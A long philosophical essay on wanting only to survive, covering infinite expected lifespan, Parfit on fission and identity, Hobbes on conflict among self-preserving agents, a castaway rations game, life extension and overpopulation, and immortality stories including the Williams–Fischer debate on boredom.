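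Eubanks (2008) distinguishes between lasting by being many and lasting by being smart. He says natural selection relies on being many, while a single individual has to rely on being smart. An individual that could copy itself could do both, if a copy's survival counts as the individual's own.

### Infinite expected life

An agent with any chance of living for ever has an infinite expected lifespan. If it simply maximises expected years, it can therefore become careless about its survival, even if survival is all it cares about. It would have no reason to prefer a 99% chance of endless life to a 1% chance, with immediate death otherwise in both cases. It would give up fifty certain years for a one-in-a-billion chance of living for ever. And once it had a good chance of endless life, it would have no reason to avoid a 50% risk of being killed this afternoon, since half of infinity is still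 infinity.

The agent could fix some of this by comparing its chances of living forever before it compares expected years, but that isn't enough. If its risk of death in year t is 0.01/t, it is certain to die eventually, yet its expected life is infinite because its chance of still being alive falls so slowly. The same is true if the risk is 0.02/t. The agent is plainly better off with the lower risk, but the two options tie on both measures.

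A better rule is to prefer one option to another if, at every future date, it gives a higher chance of being alive. This puts 0.01/t ahead of 0.02/t, and a 99% chance of endless life ahead of a 1% chance. But it doesn't rank options that are better at different times, such as one that is safer this century and another that is safer afterwards. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* discusses a harder version of the problem, in which the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, and proposes a way to extend expected value theory to cover it. For the pure survivor, a ceiling on the value of a life would also work, because then no option has infinite value.

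### What has to continue

All these calculations assume that we can tell whether the agent still exists. In *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1971) imagines a surgeon who divides your brain and puts each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have your character and seem to remember your life, which makes it hard to say whether you survived.

Parfit considers three answers. The first is that you do not survive. But people have survived with half their brains destroyed, so you would presumably survive if the surgeon transplanted one half and destroyed the other, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second is that you survive as just one of the two resulting people. They are exactly alike at first, though, so nothing could make you one rather than the other. The third is that you survive as both. But they could live at opposite ends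 of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so it is hard to call them one person, and therefore hard to say that you are identical with both.

Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters. If you divide into two people, your relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, whether or not either of them is you. He compares someone who regards division as death to someone who thinks a drug that would double his years of life would kill him. Division also gives you extra years, though they run side by side, and to treat the loss of identity through division as death is "to confuse nought with two".

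An agent that sought only to survive would have to decide which of these things it wanted. Parfit sketches a test on which a later person is you only if nobody else alive at the time is continuous with you in the same way. An agent that accepted this test, and wanted above all to remain the same person, would hope that one of the two half-brain transplants failed. It might even bribe the surgeon to make one fail, although this would not benefit the person who woke up after the other. In a later paper, Parfit explains the philosopher David Lewis's different account, on which there were two people all along who shared everything until the operation. An agent that accepted this account would have no reason to want either transplant to fail.

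If the agent cares about continuity instead, it has to decide how to count years that its copies live at the same time. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare one computer simulation of a person that runs for four years with two that run for three years each. Adding the years gives four for the first option and six for the second, while treating division as a lottery between the two branches gives four and three. They argue for adding. Running a second simulation for one year would not make the four-year one less successful, and replacing that pair with two three-year simulations loses one year and gains two. But an agent that added years would rather become ten thousand copies that each lasted a day than live for another twenty years as one person.

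Survival may also be a matter of degree. Parfit separates direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of them. Someone alive a thousand years from now might be linked to you by such a chain but remember nothing of your life and share none of your aims. Parfit suggests that the direct connections matter more. If so, a very long life gives the agent less of what it wants than you would expect from its length.

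Gustafsson and Kosonen show how large this effect could be. Suppose each year keeps a fraction w of the psychology of the year before, and the fractions multiply. From today's point of view, an endless series of equally good years is then worth

w + w² + w³ + … = w / (1 − w)

years at full strength. If w is 0.99, that comes to only 99. Infinite expected life stops being a problem for such an agent, and it would prefer the fifty certain years to the 10% chance of a thousand, by about 39 to 10. But it would also have a reason to resist changing, since every interest it lost would make its future self count for less. Parfit remarks that only the very self-satisfied would think of having some of their characteristics and desires changed as death.

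### Which of these results are inconsistent

An agent's preferences are still consistent if it refuses to climb, is indifferent between a full life and an empty one of the same length, and chooses the empty one when it lasts a second longer. An agent that loves music but hardly ever lets itself listen to it is also consistent, except that its preferences violate continuity, a rule that is open to dispute. Most people would hate to live like this, but that is only a reason not to share these agents' goals, and the agents could reply that they don't mind.

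Someone who accepts all of Yudkowsky's trades because she wants the most expected years is also consistent. She is inconsistent if she likes each trade but then, appalled by the result, pays a penny to get her original 80% chance back, because she ends up where she started with a penny less. To avoid this, she has to refuse at least one of the trades or accept the result.

When its expected life is infinite, an agent that seeks only to survive doesn't contradict itself, but its goal stops guiding it when it most needs guidance, so it has to adopt a further rule. Division raises a similar difficulty, because "I want to go on existing" is too vague to determine what the agent should tell the surgeon. The agent can make the wish more precise in several ways, but none of them follows from the wish itself.

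An agent that each day wants only to survive that day comes closest to real inconsistency. If offered a pill that would remove today's one-in-a-million risk of death but certainly kill it tomorrow, the agent would take it. Tomorrow it would give anything it has for an antidote, even though its preferences are consistent on each day.

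## When one agent's survival costs another's

A pure survivor living alone has only accidents and decay to worry about. Among other agents, it may be able to last longer only if one of them dies sooner. This suggests an objection to the existence-first view: agents who put their own existence above everything else are in a zero-sum contest, where whatever one gains another must lose.

### Hobbes on why people who want to live fight

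The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asks how people would live without a government strong enough to restrain them. His answer in chapter 13 goes roughly like this:

1. People are nearly equal in their power to kill. The weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others.
2. Because they are equal in ability, they are equally hopeful of getting what they want.
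3. If two people want the same thing and can't both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.
4. So anyone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to come and take it, and perhaps his life as well. The invaders are then in the same danger from someone else.
5. Since nobody can trust anybody, the most reasonable way to be safe is to overpower others first, until no one is left who could be a threat.

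The result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain for days rather than a single shower. People may seldom fight, but as long as each knows that the others are ready to, nobody has reason to farm land or build anything a stranger could take.

The near-equality matters because someone whom nobody could hurt would have no reason to strike first. Even people who aren't greedy can have a reason to attack. Hobbes says that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, while others would be content to live "at ease within modest bounds". But the modest ones can't last long by only defending themselves. A farmer with plenty of food, who can't tell which kind of neighbour he has, therefore has a reason to attack. His neighbour may be just as contented, but he can see that the farmer has this reason, which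 gives him one too. They may fight even though there is enough for both.

As evidence, Hobbes points out that people lock their doors even where there are laws and police, and that kings keep forts and guns on their frontiers. Locking a door is only defence, though, and his argument works only if people also attack. Kings have also pointed guns at each other for years without firing, so fear doesn't always lead to a first strike.

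Hobbes names competition, distrust and glory as the main causes of quarrel. Quarrels over glory are fights about signs of disrespect, such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". A pure survivor would not fight a duel over an insult unless ignoring it would make him look easy to attack. He also would not enjoy conquest for its own sake. So a world of pure survivors would have fewer causes of war than the one Hobbes describes, where people who love power make life dangerous for those who would rather be left alone.

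Hobbes does not hold the existence-first view himself. He says that people fight mainly to preserve themselves but sometimes only for pleasure, and in chapter 11 of the same book he denies that there is any ultimate aim or greatest good of the sort the old moral philosophers wrote about. But his argument from distrust requires only that people strongly want to stay alive, as pure survivors certainly do.

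### The same wish as a reason for peace

At the end of chapter 13, Hobbes lists the passions that incline people to peace: the fear of death, the desire for the things that make life comfortable, and the hope of getting them by working. So the fear of death that made the farmer attack his neighbour also gives him a reason to stop.

Chapter 14 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* argues that in a state of war each person may use anything that helps him stay alive, even another person's body. But while everyone claims this right, nobody can be sure of living out a normal lifespan, however strong or clever he is. It is therefore rational for each person to seek peace as far as he has any hope of getting it, and to use every advantage of war if he has none. He should also give up his right to everything, provided that others do the same, and be content with as much freedom against others as he would allow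 them against himself.

Hobbes argues that a person has no reason to give up his right to do whatever he thinks will preserve him if others won't give up theirs, since he would only make himself their prey. Two people may both prefer peace and still fight because neither can be sure that the other will keep it. Hobbes thinks they need a common power that both of them fear. An agent whose only ultimate goal is survival would keep the peace under such a power because breaking it would be more dangerous. But it would also kill a neighbour whenever it could gain by doing so and was certain not to be caught, so this kind of peace depends heavily on detecting those who break it.

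Hobbes says nobody can sign away the right to resist someone who is trying to kill him. People give up rights to get something good for themselves, and he can't see what good they could get from giving up this one. A condemned man may therefore fight his guards. A society of pure survivors could have laws, courts and trade on these terms, but it would have trouble finding soldiers. It couldn't appeal to love of country or family, so it would have to make running away more dangerous than fighting, and the officers who punished deserters would want to stay out of danger too.

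### Ten rations

Two castaways, Anna and Ben, have ten rations and no prospect of more. Each needs one a day and dies on the first day without one. If Anna lives for *a* days, Ben can live for at most 10 − *a* days. The other loses a day for every day one of them gains, so the charge is correct here.

They could take five rations each. But suppose a fight would spoil one ration and kill the loser at once, leaving nine for the winner. Suppose also that whoever attacks first wins seven times out of ten, and that the odds are even if both attack together. The table gives the average number of days each would live.

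| | Ben holds back | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anna holds back | Anna 5, Ben 5 | Anna 2.7, Ben 6.3 |
| Anna attacks | Anna 6.3, Ben 2.7 | Anna 4.5, Ben 4.5 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna lives longer on average if she attacks, and the same is true of Ben. If each wants to maximize their expected days of life, they both attack and average 4.5 days, although they could have had five each. This is the farmer's problem in numerical form. The situation is no longer strictly zero-sum, because both of them lose when a ration is spoiled.

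A small change, such as a door that bolts from the inside, might keep the peace. If it cut the first attacker's chance of winning to 55%, attacking would bring an average of 4.95 days, and each of them would do better to hold back as long as the other did. They would still have to trust each other, but that trust would now be enough to prevent an attack.

How long they need to live also matters. If a ship will rescue them after five days, they can share the food and both survive, so they have no reason to fight unless one wants extra safety. If the ship will come after eight days, sharing kills them both. Each would prefer drawing lots to sharing, because it gives each an even chance of rescue. But if Ben draws the short straw and survival is all he wants, he has no reason to keep the agreement, and Hobbes would not expect him to. He might keep it if he also cared about Anna or about keeping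 his word.

Now suppose there are fish. Working alone, each castaway catches six rations a week, one fewer than a person needs. Working a net together, they catch sixteen. If they divide the ten stored rations and separate, each can cover the shortfall for five weeks. If Anna kills Ben and takes all ten, she can cover hers for ten weeks. If they fish together, they have two rations to spare every week and can both survive for as long as the fish last. Killing Ben would be a mistake even if Anna cared nothing for him. She also has less to fear from him, since he needs her to hold the other end of the net.

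If Anna cares only about her own survival, Ben's life still matters to her, but only because he is useful. If he breaks his arm, she may feed him until it heals, but she has no reason to go on feeding him if it never will.

Most of the things that keep people alive are more like the fish than the ten rations, because people can produce more food and medicine by working together. But some, such as donor hearts, are more like the rations. Savulescu (2025) writes in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that only about a third of the children who need a heart transplant receive one. While hearts are this scarce, giving one to a child means that another child goes without. For such shortages, Savulescu describes the philosopher John Harris's "fair innings" argument, on which people have equal claims to scarce life-saving treatment until they have lived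 for about seventy years, or perhaps now eighty. This rule limits how much survival anyone can claim at the expense of others, so a pure survivor would support it only until they reached the age limit.

### What it takes to make survivors rivals

Anna and Ben are rivals in the original case because the amount of food is fixed, each always wants to live longer, and neither cares whether the other survives. If the food supply can grow, they can both live longer. If each wants only to last until the ship comes, there may be enough food for both. If Anna is Ben's mother, she may offer him her rations, and he may be reluctant to take them.

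Two agents' survival can conflict even when no material resource is scarce. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a prince who threatens to execute a man unless he testifies falsely against an honourable person whom the prince wants to destroy. The prince has made it impossible for both men to be safe. Kant thinks the man might not dare to say whether he would refuse, but would have to admit that he could. A man who gave his own existence absolute priority would lie, unless he expected lying to put him in greater danger.

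People can also fight when these conditions don't hold. The two contented farmers have enough food, but they fight because each is afraid of the other. A reliable sheriff would help them much more than extra food would.

### Ends that people can share

Anna and Ben can both truthfully say "I want to go on existing", but Anna wants Anna to exist and Ben wants Ben to. Kant makes this point about happiness with a joke about Francis I of France, who supposedly promised that he wanted whatever his brother Charles wanted, when both wanted Milan. Kant concludes that although everyone desires happiness, this desire can't serve as a law for everyone, because each person wants his own happiness and these aims are compatible only by chance.

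The same is true of survival, but this doesn't make it irrational for Anna to want above all to survive. Two chess players can each want to win without either being confused. Kant was looking for a principle that everyone could adopt as a law, and Anna doesn't have to claim she has one. But she can't offer her goal to Ben as a reason to help her. To have a reason, he would have to care about her or get something out of helping.

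Many valued ends, unlike one's own survival, can be achieved by someone else. Suppose Anna and Ben are doctors who most want the world to have a cure for malaria. Either of them could work out the last step in ten days but not in five. They have their ten rations and can leave notes for whoever finds the island. They may argue about who is more likely to succeed, but both want that person to have the food. The one who goes without dies but may still get what they wanted most. Two pure survivors couldn't settle the matter this way, because neither would achieve their goal through the other's survival.

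However, a doctor who wants to be the one to discover the cure has an end that others can't share, and so does someone who lives for her own pleasure. And people can share the end of keeping something in existence, as parents do when they both want their daughter to live, or as citizens do when they defend a town. An agent that counted its copies' survival as its own would also share an end with them. So Anna and Ben are divided because each cares only about one particular person's existence, and that person is different for each.

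In a case that Savulescu adapts from the philosopher John Taurek, a storm is coming and a rescue vessel has time to reach either one sailor to the north or five to the south. If each sailor wants only to survive, one wants the vessel to go north and five want it to go south. If all six want as many people as possible to survive, they all want it to go south, including the sailor who will drown. When Savulescu and his colleagues put the choice to 109 members of the public, 107 said they would save the five and two said they would toss a coin. They answered as bystanders, so we don't know how many would have said the same if they had been the sailor to the north.

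A valued end can cause as much conflict as the desire to survive. A man who wants to build as many temples to his god as he can might take his neighbours' fields for quarries, and they would starve. Another man who wants temples to the same god can work with him, which is worse for the neighbours, while one who worships a different god will fight him for the stone. The builder can always use more stone today, whereas someone who only wants to survive needs a limited amount of food today and wants the rest as insurance. Each extra sack of grain makes him a little safer, but usually by less than the last one did. So if robbing people is dangerous, he may stop well before the builder does.

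### Whether long lives leave room for anyone else

Someone who harms nobody alive may still take up a place that somebody else would have had. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this was a reason not to extend life indefinitely. In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), he says civilisation has a duty to fight premature death from hunger, disease and war wherever it occurs, but he objects to pushing back the natural limit itself.

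Places in the world are like the ten rations to the extent that the longer each person lives, the fewer people can be born. If the world can support N people and each lives for L years, about N/L people can be born each year. With eight billion people, that is 100 million births a year if lives last eighty years, and ten million if they last 800. Over eight centuries, people would live the same total number of years in either case, but with the longer lives those years would be divided among a tenth as many people.

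In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) says that "if we abolish death, we must abolish procreation as well". This is not quite right. If a billion people who never died had one child per couple, and their descendants did the same, each generation would be half the size of the last and the total would never reach two billion. But after about thirty generations there would be hardly any children, so he is right about the eventual result. In practice, accidents and some diseases would still kill people. If everyone kept the death rate of Americans aged thirty, 0.13% a year, a world of eight billion could have about ten million births a year without growing.

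Jonas argues that humanity needs newcomers. Older people have found their answers and settled into their ways, while the young see the world for the first time and ask about things that everyone else has stopped noticing. Each is also a new individual, unlike anyone before. If fewer young people arrive, he thinks, humanity may sink into boredom and routine. He doesn't rest his case on the people who would never be born. That would be hard to do, because a child who is never conceived doesn't miss anything, whereas Ben goes hungry if Anna eats his rations.

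The American philosopher John K. Davis defends life extension and takes the problem of overpopulation seriously. In Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, he reports projections he made with the demographer Shahin Davoudpour. He says that a billion people who lived to 150 on average and had 1.5 children per woman would triple within 125 years and then stay at three billion. The tripling is plausible if they all start as young adults, because several generations would then be alive together. But the population couldn't stay at that level, because each generation would be only about three-quarters the size of the last. With half a child per woman, the population would rise by a third and then decline.

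Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice, under which people may have either a life-extension treatment or as many children as they like, but not both. He argues that governments may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others, and that overpopulation would harm people who couldn't afford the treatment or didn't want it. He also argues that those who take it have in effect agreed to the limit on children. *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, by Davoudpour and Davis, replies to the objection that life extension is wrong because society will probably fail to enforce any such limit. In a review of *New Methuselahs*, Davis's 2018 book on life extension, Agar thinks Davis mentions the possible bad effects on society but plays them down.

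Forced Choice would prevent overcrowding by reducing the number of young people, but Jonas's main worry was that there would be too few of them.

An earlier article by Davis, *Life-extension and the malthusian objection* (2005), tries to settle the matter by counting years. It argues that if a minority of each generation wants much longer lives, the extra years they would lose under a ban probably outnumber all the years lived by the majority who don't want them. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* works through a version of this calculation for a hundred people. Thirty-one want both the treatment and children, and at 500 years each they would live 15,500 years in total. Nineteen would choose the treatment over children and live 9,500 years in total, and fifty would choose children and live 100 years each, or 5,000 in total. The first group's years outnumber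 those of the other two combined, even though giving the first group what it wants leads to overpopulation.

This way of counting gives one person who might live for 500 years as much weight as five who will live for 100. It also leaves out the people who would have been born later. If the number of places is fixed, a few long lives add up to the same number of years as many short ones, so adding up years gives no reason to prefer either.

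Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025), in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, reply more directly to the claim that the old must die to make room for the young. They say that when deaths from malaria fell, birth rates fell even further, and population growth slowed. They add that long-lived countries such as Japan and Italy are shrinking, and that science and society change at least as fast now as they did when lives were shorter. They suggest term limits and changes to academic tenure for cases where the old hold on to power for too long.

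Term limits would probably help with senators and professors. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the past rise in average lifespan came from saving children, which adds young people, so it is a poor guide to a country where most people are over a hundred. Falling birth rates make overpopulation less likely, but they also make the young scarcer, which is again what Jonas feared. His claim is uncertain too, since nobody knows whether people of 150 with healthy brains would be set in their ways.

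Jonas knows that someone might accept everything he says about humanity and still want to be an exception. He answers that she would be mistaken about her own good. A mind has limited room, so if she lived on indefinitely, she would either lose her past, and with it her identity, or live in the past and have no real present. He says that he was still moved by the works he had grown old with but could no longer understand the art being made around him. A pure survivor wouldn't mind being a stranger to the present. Losing her identity would worry her, but forgetting need not amount to that, just as a woman of eighty who has forgotten most of her schooldays doesn't think that the schoolgirl died.

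The argument from later generations applies equally to someone who wants to live 800 years to do mathematics, because she takes up a place for as long as a pure survivor would. Unlike a pure survivor, she might give up her place if she thought younger mathematicians would do better work. But a pure survivor would find Forced Choice easy to obey, since she doesn't want children for their own sake. The people most likely to break it are those who want both to live for centuries and to have large families.

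## What stories of immortality warn against

Jonas worried mostly about how very long lives would affect everyone else, but storytellers have more often warned that an endless life would be bad for the person living it. Their stories work like thought experiments in which the writer changes one condition of human life, such as the certainty of death, and keeps others. An immortal character's misery may therefore come from what the writer changed or from something the writer kept.

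### Life without youth

In the *Homeric Hymn to Aphrodite*, a Greek poem from around the seventh century BC, the goddess of the dawn falls in love with the Trojan Tithonus and asks Zeus to make him immortal. Zeus agrees, but she has forgotten to ask for lasting youth. The couple are happy until his first grey hairs appear. Then she stops sleeping with him, though she still feeds him and gives him fine clothes. When he can no longer move his limbs, she puts him in a room and closes the doors, and he babbles there for ever.

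The Sibyl of Cumae makes the same mistake in Book 14 of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*. Apollo offers her a wish, and she asks for as many birthdays as there are grains in a heap of dust. He offers her youth as well if she will sleep with him, but she refuses. When she tells this story, she has lived seven hundred years and has three hundred left, and she expects to shrink until people know her only by her voice. In Petronius's *Satyricon*, a Roman novel, a dinner host claims to have seen her hanging in a jar. When boys asked her what she wanted, she said she wanted to die.

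Both stories remove death, or postpone it for a thousand years, but leave ageing as it was. They show how bad it would be to decay without dying, which is no reason to fear a long life in good health. In the hymn, Aphrodite tells Anchises, her mortal lover, that she wouldn't want him to be immortal in the way Tithonus is, but that if he could keep his present looks and build, she would feel no sorrow.

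In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a few children in Luggnagg are born with a red spot over the left eyebrow, which means they will never die. Before meeting any of these Struldbrugs, Gulliver says that if he were one, he would get rich, study everything, record events and become a source of wisdom for the nation. His hosts laugh, and one explains that Gulliver has assumed he would stay young, but Struldbrugs keep ageing. By eighty they are "opinionative, peevish, covetous, morose, vain, talkative", and by ninety they have lost their teeth, their hair and their sense of taste. They can't enjoy reading, because they forget the beginning of a sentence before they reach the end.

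Swift adds some troubles that don't come from ageing and would be hard on a healthy immortal too. The law treats Struldbrugs as dead at eighty, so their heirs take their estates, and the language changes so much that after two hundred years they can hardly talk to their neighbours. But Luggnagg could change its laws, and a healthy immortal could learn the new words as they came in.

Someone whose only ultimate goal was to keep existing would accept Tithonus's immortality, even though he never stopped aging, and would think the Sibyl's only mistake was asking for too few years. A reader who would refuse both of these lives could still want a thousand healthy years.

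### Life with nothing left to want

*The Makropulos Case* (1922), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, is about a woman who lives for centuries without ageing. Elina Makropulos is a beautiful and famous singer whose father, a court physician, gave her an elixir that lasts three hundred years. By Williams's count, she is 342 and has been 42 for three centuries. She has changed her name many times, always keeping the initials E. M. Nothing gives her joy, and she says that singing and keeping silent are the same to her.

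In the play, Elina's elixir is wearing off, and she has come looking for the recipe because she is terrified of dying. For a while she is close to wanting survival and nothing else. But when she gets the recipe she decides not to use it, and a young woman burns it while some older men protest. The men have been arguing over what to do with it. One wants to give everyone three hundred years, since people barely have time to learn anything in sixty, and another wants to keep it for the strongest. According to Hektoen International, the Czech composer Leoš Janáček left this debate out of his opera based on the play and made Elina more sympathetic. His audience sees how tired she is without hearing anyone argue that other people might use the time better.

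Elina has kept her health, looks and talent, but no one else lives as long as she does. She has to hide her age, and she outlives everyone she loves. Her coldness might come from three centuries of lying and bereavement, in which case the company of people who live as long as she does could help her more than death would.

In "The Immortal" (1947), by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, a Roman officer drinks from a river that makes people immortal and learns that the silent cave-dwellers nearby are the Immortals he was looking for. One of them is Homer, who barely remembers the *Odyssey*. They believe that in infinite time everything happens to everyone, so they have stopped caring what anyone does. When one of them falls into a deep quarry, where he burns with thirst but can't die, they take seventy years to throw him a rope. They later reason that if one river gives immortality, another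 must take it away, and they scatter to look for it. The officer finds it in 1921, and when a thorn scratches his hand, he is happy to see it bleed because he is mortal again.

The Immortals' reasoning has gaps. An endless life doesn't have to include everything, since a man could spend eternity walking between the same two villages, and one who has given up poetry will never compose the *Odyssey*. Even if everything eventually happens to everyone, getting the rope in the first week would have made a great difference to the man in the quarry.

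His seventy years of thirst are also much worse than boredom. Noonan (2013), in *The Life-Value of Death*, argues that death makes all harms finite and therefore bearable. Someone who could never die might suffer without end, which is a strong reason to want to be able to die, but not a reason to die at eighty or any other fixed age.

### Williams's dilemma

Williams considers whether Elina was just unlucky in her circumstances or her temperament, and decides that she wasn't. He thinks that any human being who lived long enough would end up like her. Pereira and Timmerman, in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, mention the nickname "immortality curmudgeons" for philosophers who follow him. His argument goes roughly like this:

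1. A person has reason to want a future life only if the one who lives it will be her, and only if that life is suitably related to what she now wants to live for.
2. Over an endless life, her character either stays much the same or changes.
3. If it stays the same, only a limited range of experiences and projects will suit her. She will eventually get through all of them, and after that nothing will be left to interest her.
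4. If it changes enough to give her new interests, her later satisfactions won't answer to the desires that now make her want to live.
5. So she has no reason to want an endless life.

Greene (2017) points out in *Value in Very Long Lives* that step 3 doesn't depend on living for ever. A woman with two hundred possible projects that take five years each would finish them in a thousand years. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler similarly objects, according to IEET, that Williams's examples are not really about immortality. Williams doesn't say how to work out when a person's interests would end, and Elina's three hundred years are just the length that Čapek chose for his elixir. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still hope to live for ten thousand years.

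Mitchell-Yellin sees a problem in Williams's account of Elina. Williams seems to think that a person remains the same only if she keeps some of her categorical desires, the ones that can give her a reason to live. If Elina has lost all of hers, the bored 342-year-old woman isn't Elina. If she still has them but they no longer move her, Williams needs something besides desires to explain what has gone wrong.

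The dilemma also doesn't work against a pure survivor. She can't use up her wish to go on existing, because there is always more existence to come. As long as she keeps that wish, the later years will give her exactly what she wants now. She might be extremely bored, but she would have no reason to mind. Williams could answer only by returning to his claim that the bare desire to stay alive needs the support of some other desire. Without that claim, his argument about tedium counts against endless life only for people who have other ends, so it doesn't count against the existence-first view.

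### Pleasures people can repeat

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer gave the best-known reply to step 3 in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He says that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that he can, feel deeply satisfied, and never want to climb it again. Other pleasures are repeatable if they are spaced out. Even lobster would soon become unpleasant three times a day, but Fischer sees no reason why he should ever stop loving Bach's second partita for solo violin, provided that he doesn't play it all day.

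Fischer also thinks Williams sets the standard too high. Williams asks for something that would make boredom unthinkable, as if an immortal had to do one thing forever and enjoy every minute of it. We don't ask this of ordinary lives, which can be well worth living even with long stretches of boredom or pain. An immortal could mix friendship, music, exercise and study, as people do now.

This is a good answer to the claim that endless life must be boring. It is weaker as a prediction, because nobody has repeated a pleasure for long enough to test it. Suppose Fischer listens to the partita once a month for sixty years, or 720 times, and each hearing permanently removes one ten-thousandth of his remaining pleasure. At the end he still enjoys it 93% as much as he did at first, and would probably not notice the loss. After 10,000 years and 120,000 hearings, less than a thousandth of one per cent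 of the pleasure is left. Nobody could tell from a normal lifetime whether his pleasure recovers fully between hearings or only almost fully.

Some pursuits may avoid this problem because they keep changing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) suggests that the desire for knowledge might never run out. A mathematician who proves a theorem usually finds new questions to ask. Williams objects that someone completely absorbed in intellectual work for ever would have lost herself in it, so it is unclear that she would be the one living this life. Fischer replies that losing oneself in a problem means thinking about the problem instead of oneself. The thoughts are still the mathematician's own, and she can look forward to having them.

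### Turning into someone else

Fischer answers step 4 with an example. A woman who loves the excitement of Manhattan may expect to prefer a quiet flat somewhere warm when she is old. She doesn't want that life now, but she doesn't think it would be better to die first. Fischer thinks it matters how she changes. She can accept becoming a different sort of person if the change comes from reflecting on her experience, but she would object if someone brainwashed her.

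Moving from Manhattan to Florida is a small change compared with what could happen in three thousand years. She might accept each change from the point of view of the person she had become, and arrive at a life that wouldn't appeal to her now. Williams could then be right that she has no reason now to want to be alive in the year 5000. But it wouldn't follow that she would ever have a reason to die, since at each stage she would have plenty to live for. Step 4 therefore doesn't support Williams's claim that endless life would be intolerable. At most, it shows that she can't look forward to the distant part of it.

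Mitchell-Yellin thinks a greater danger is that the things a person values will disappear. A woman might never tire of her village, her friends and the songs they sing together, and still outlive all of them. This danger fits the stories of Elina and the Struldbrugs rather well. How serious it is depends on what she values and whether other people live as long as she does, because an immortal with immortal friends would lose less.

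### Boredom and forgetting

Williams uses "boredom" for more than one condition. A prisoner in solitary confinement is bored, as Greene says, because he can't do any of the things he wants to do, though he may have a great deal to live for. Elina is bored because she no longer wants to do things, even though she could do almost anything.

The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), distinguish situational boredom, a response to a particular thing such as a dull lecture, from habitual boredom, in which a person finds nearly everything dull. Repetition can easily cause situational boredom, but Williams's argument depends on habitual boredom, and they argue from psychological research that he hasn't shown why an immortal would have to suffer from it. Some teenagers are bored with everything despite having done almost nothing, and some old people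 enjoy the same walk every morning. However, psychologists have studied only people with lives of ordinary length, so we can't infer from their findings how many people would be habitually bored at 342. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), also distinguish several kinds of boredom and of immortality, and for various combinations of these they reject the claim that immortality must be boring.

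Greene also replies that doctors already treat depression with drugs, and nobody thinks the patient stops being herself when she recovers. If future doctors could treat boredom the same way, Williams would have to show that a person must get bored to remain who she is. Williams suggested that a person who isn't bored may be failing to notice or reflect enough, so he might say that the drug would only stop her from seeing that nothing was left for her. But if the drug restored her interest in music, it is hard to see what she would be failing to notice.

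Greene's other reply is that experiences bore us only if we remember having had them before. Suppose a woman has a list of things she likes doing that takes three hundred years to complete, and she forgets everything that happened more than two hundred years ago. She could go through the list in order forever and never feel that she was repeating herself. She forgets gradually, as people already do, which makes her case different from the one Williams considered, where life comes in separate stages and all memory is wiped out between them. Williams objected that the person now has no link to those later stages.

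Forgetting would interfere with some of an immortal's ends more than others. She could enjoy a delicious meal even if she had eaten the same dish four centuries earlier. But a mathematician would have to learn her subject again, and two friends of five hundred years would not remember how they had met.

### Whether to take the elixir

In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. People with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Gorman suggests that a person might escape the worst kind of boredom by continually finding new projects that suit her, having one that stays interesting for ever, or returning to old ones after forgetting them. Each of these depends on traits that she probably can't assess in herself at forty.

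How much the risk of endless misery matters depends on whether a person can change her mind. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) describes an irreversible elixir that also rules out suicide. Even a small chance of endless misery would then be a strong reason to refuse. But if she takes a dose every year and can stop, she needs to judge only whether the next year will be worth living. Elina has a similar choice, but only once every three hundred years. She grew tired of her very long life and turned down the next dose. If some of those years were good, her story is a reason to want an elixir that wears off.

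In *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2026), Pollen raises a worry that applies even to people who never get bored. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, he suggests that our choices matter because we will die. An immortal can always put things off, and may never commit to anything. There is some truth in this, since people often work harder as a deadline approaches, but an immortal would still have deadlines. A woman of seventy who will never die still has to be at her granddaughter's wedding in June, and if she misses it she can't go the following year. Greene likewise imagines a very long-lived philosophy professor with fifty years left on his contract.

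### Gilgamesh and the cost of looking

In the Babylonian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which Andrew George translated in 1999, the hero tries to escape death and fails. After his friend Enkidu dies, Gilgamesh is terrified of dying too and travels to the edge of the world to find Uta-napishti, a survivor of the Flood to whom the gods gave eternal life. Uta-napishti challenges him to stay awake for six days and seven nights, but he falls asleep at once. Before he leaves, Gilgamesh learns of a plant at the bottom of the water that makes old people young again. He dives down and gets it, but decides to test it on an old man at home before eating any himself. On the way, a snake steals the plant while he is bathing and sheds its skin as it leaves, and Gilgamesh sits down and weeps.

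In an older Babylonian version of the Epic of Gilgamesh, a tavern-keeper tells Gilgamesh that he won't find the eternal life he is looking for, because the gods kept it for themselves when they made human beings. She advises him to eat well, dance, wear clean clothes, and enjoy his wife and the child who holds his hand.

The plant seems to have worked for the snake, and nothing in the epic suggests that Gilgamesh would have regretted eating it. His mistake, if he made one, was to spend years of his life looking for extra years he couldn't get. Suppose he has thirty years left, the search will take ten of them, and he has a 1% chance of gaining five hundred more. On average he gains five years and gives up ten at home. If the years on the road are worth nothing to him, he should stay home, but with a 3% chance of success he should go. The tavern-keeper's advice is right if, as she believes,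 he has no chance at all.

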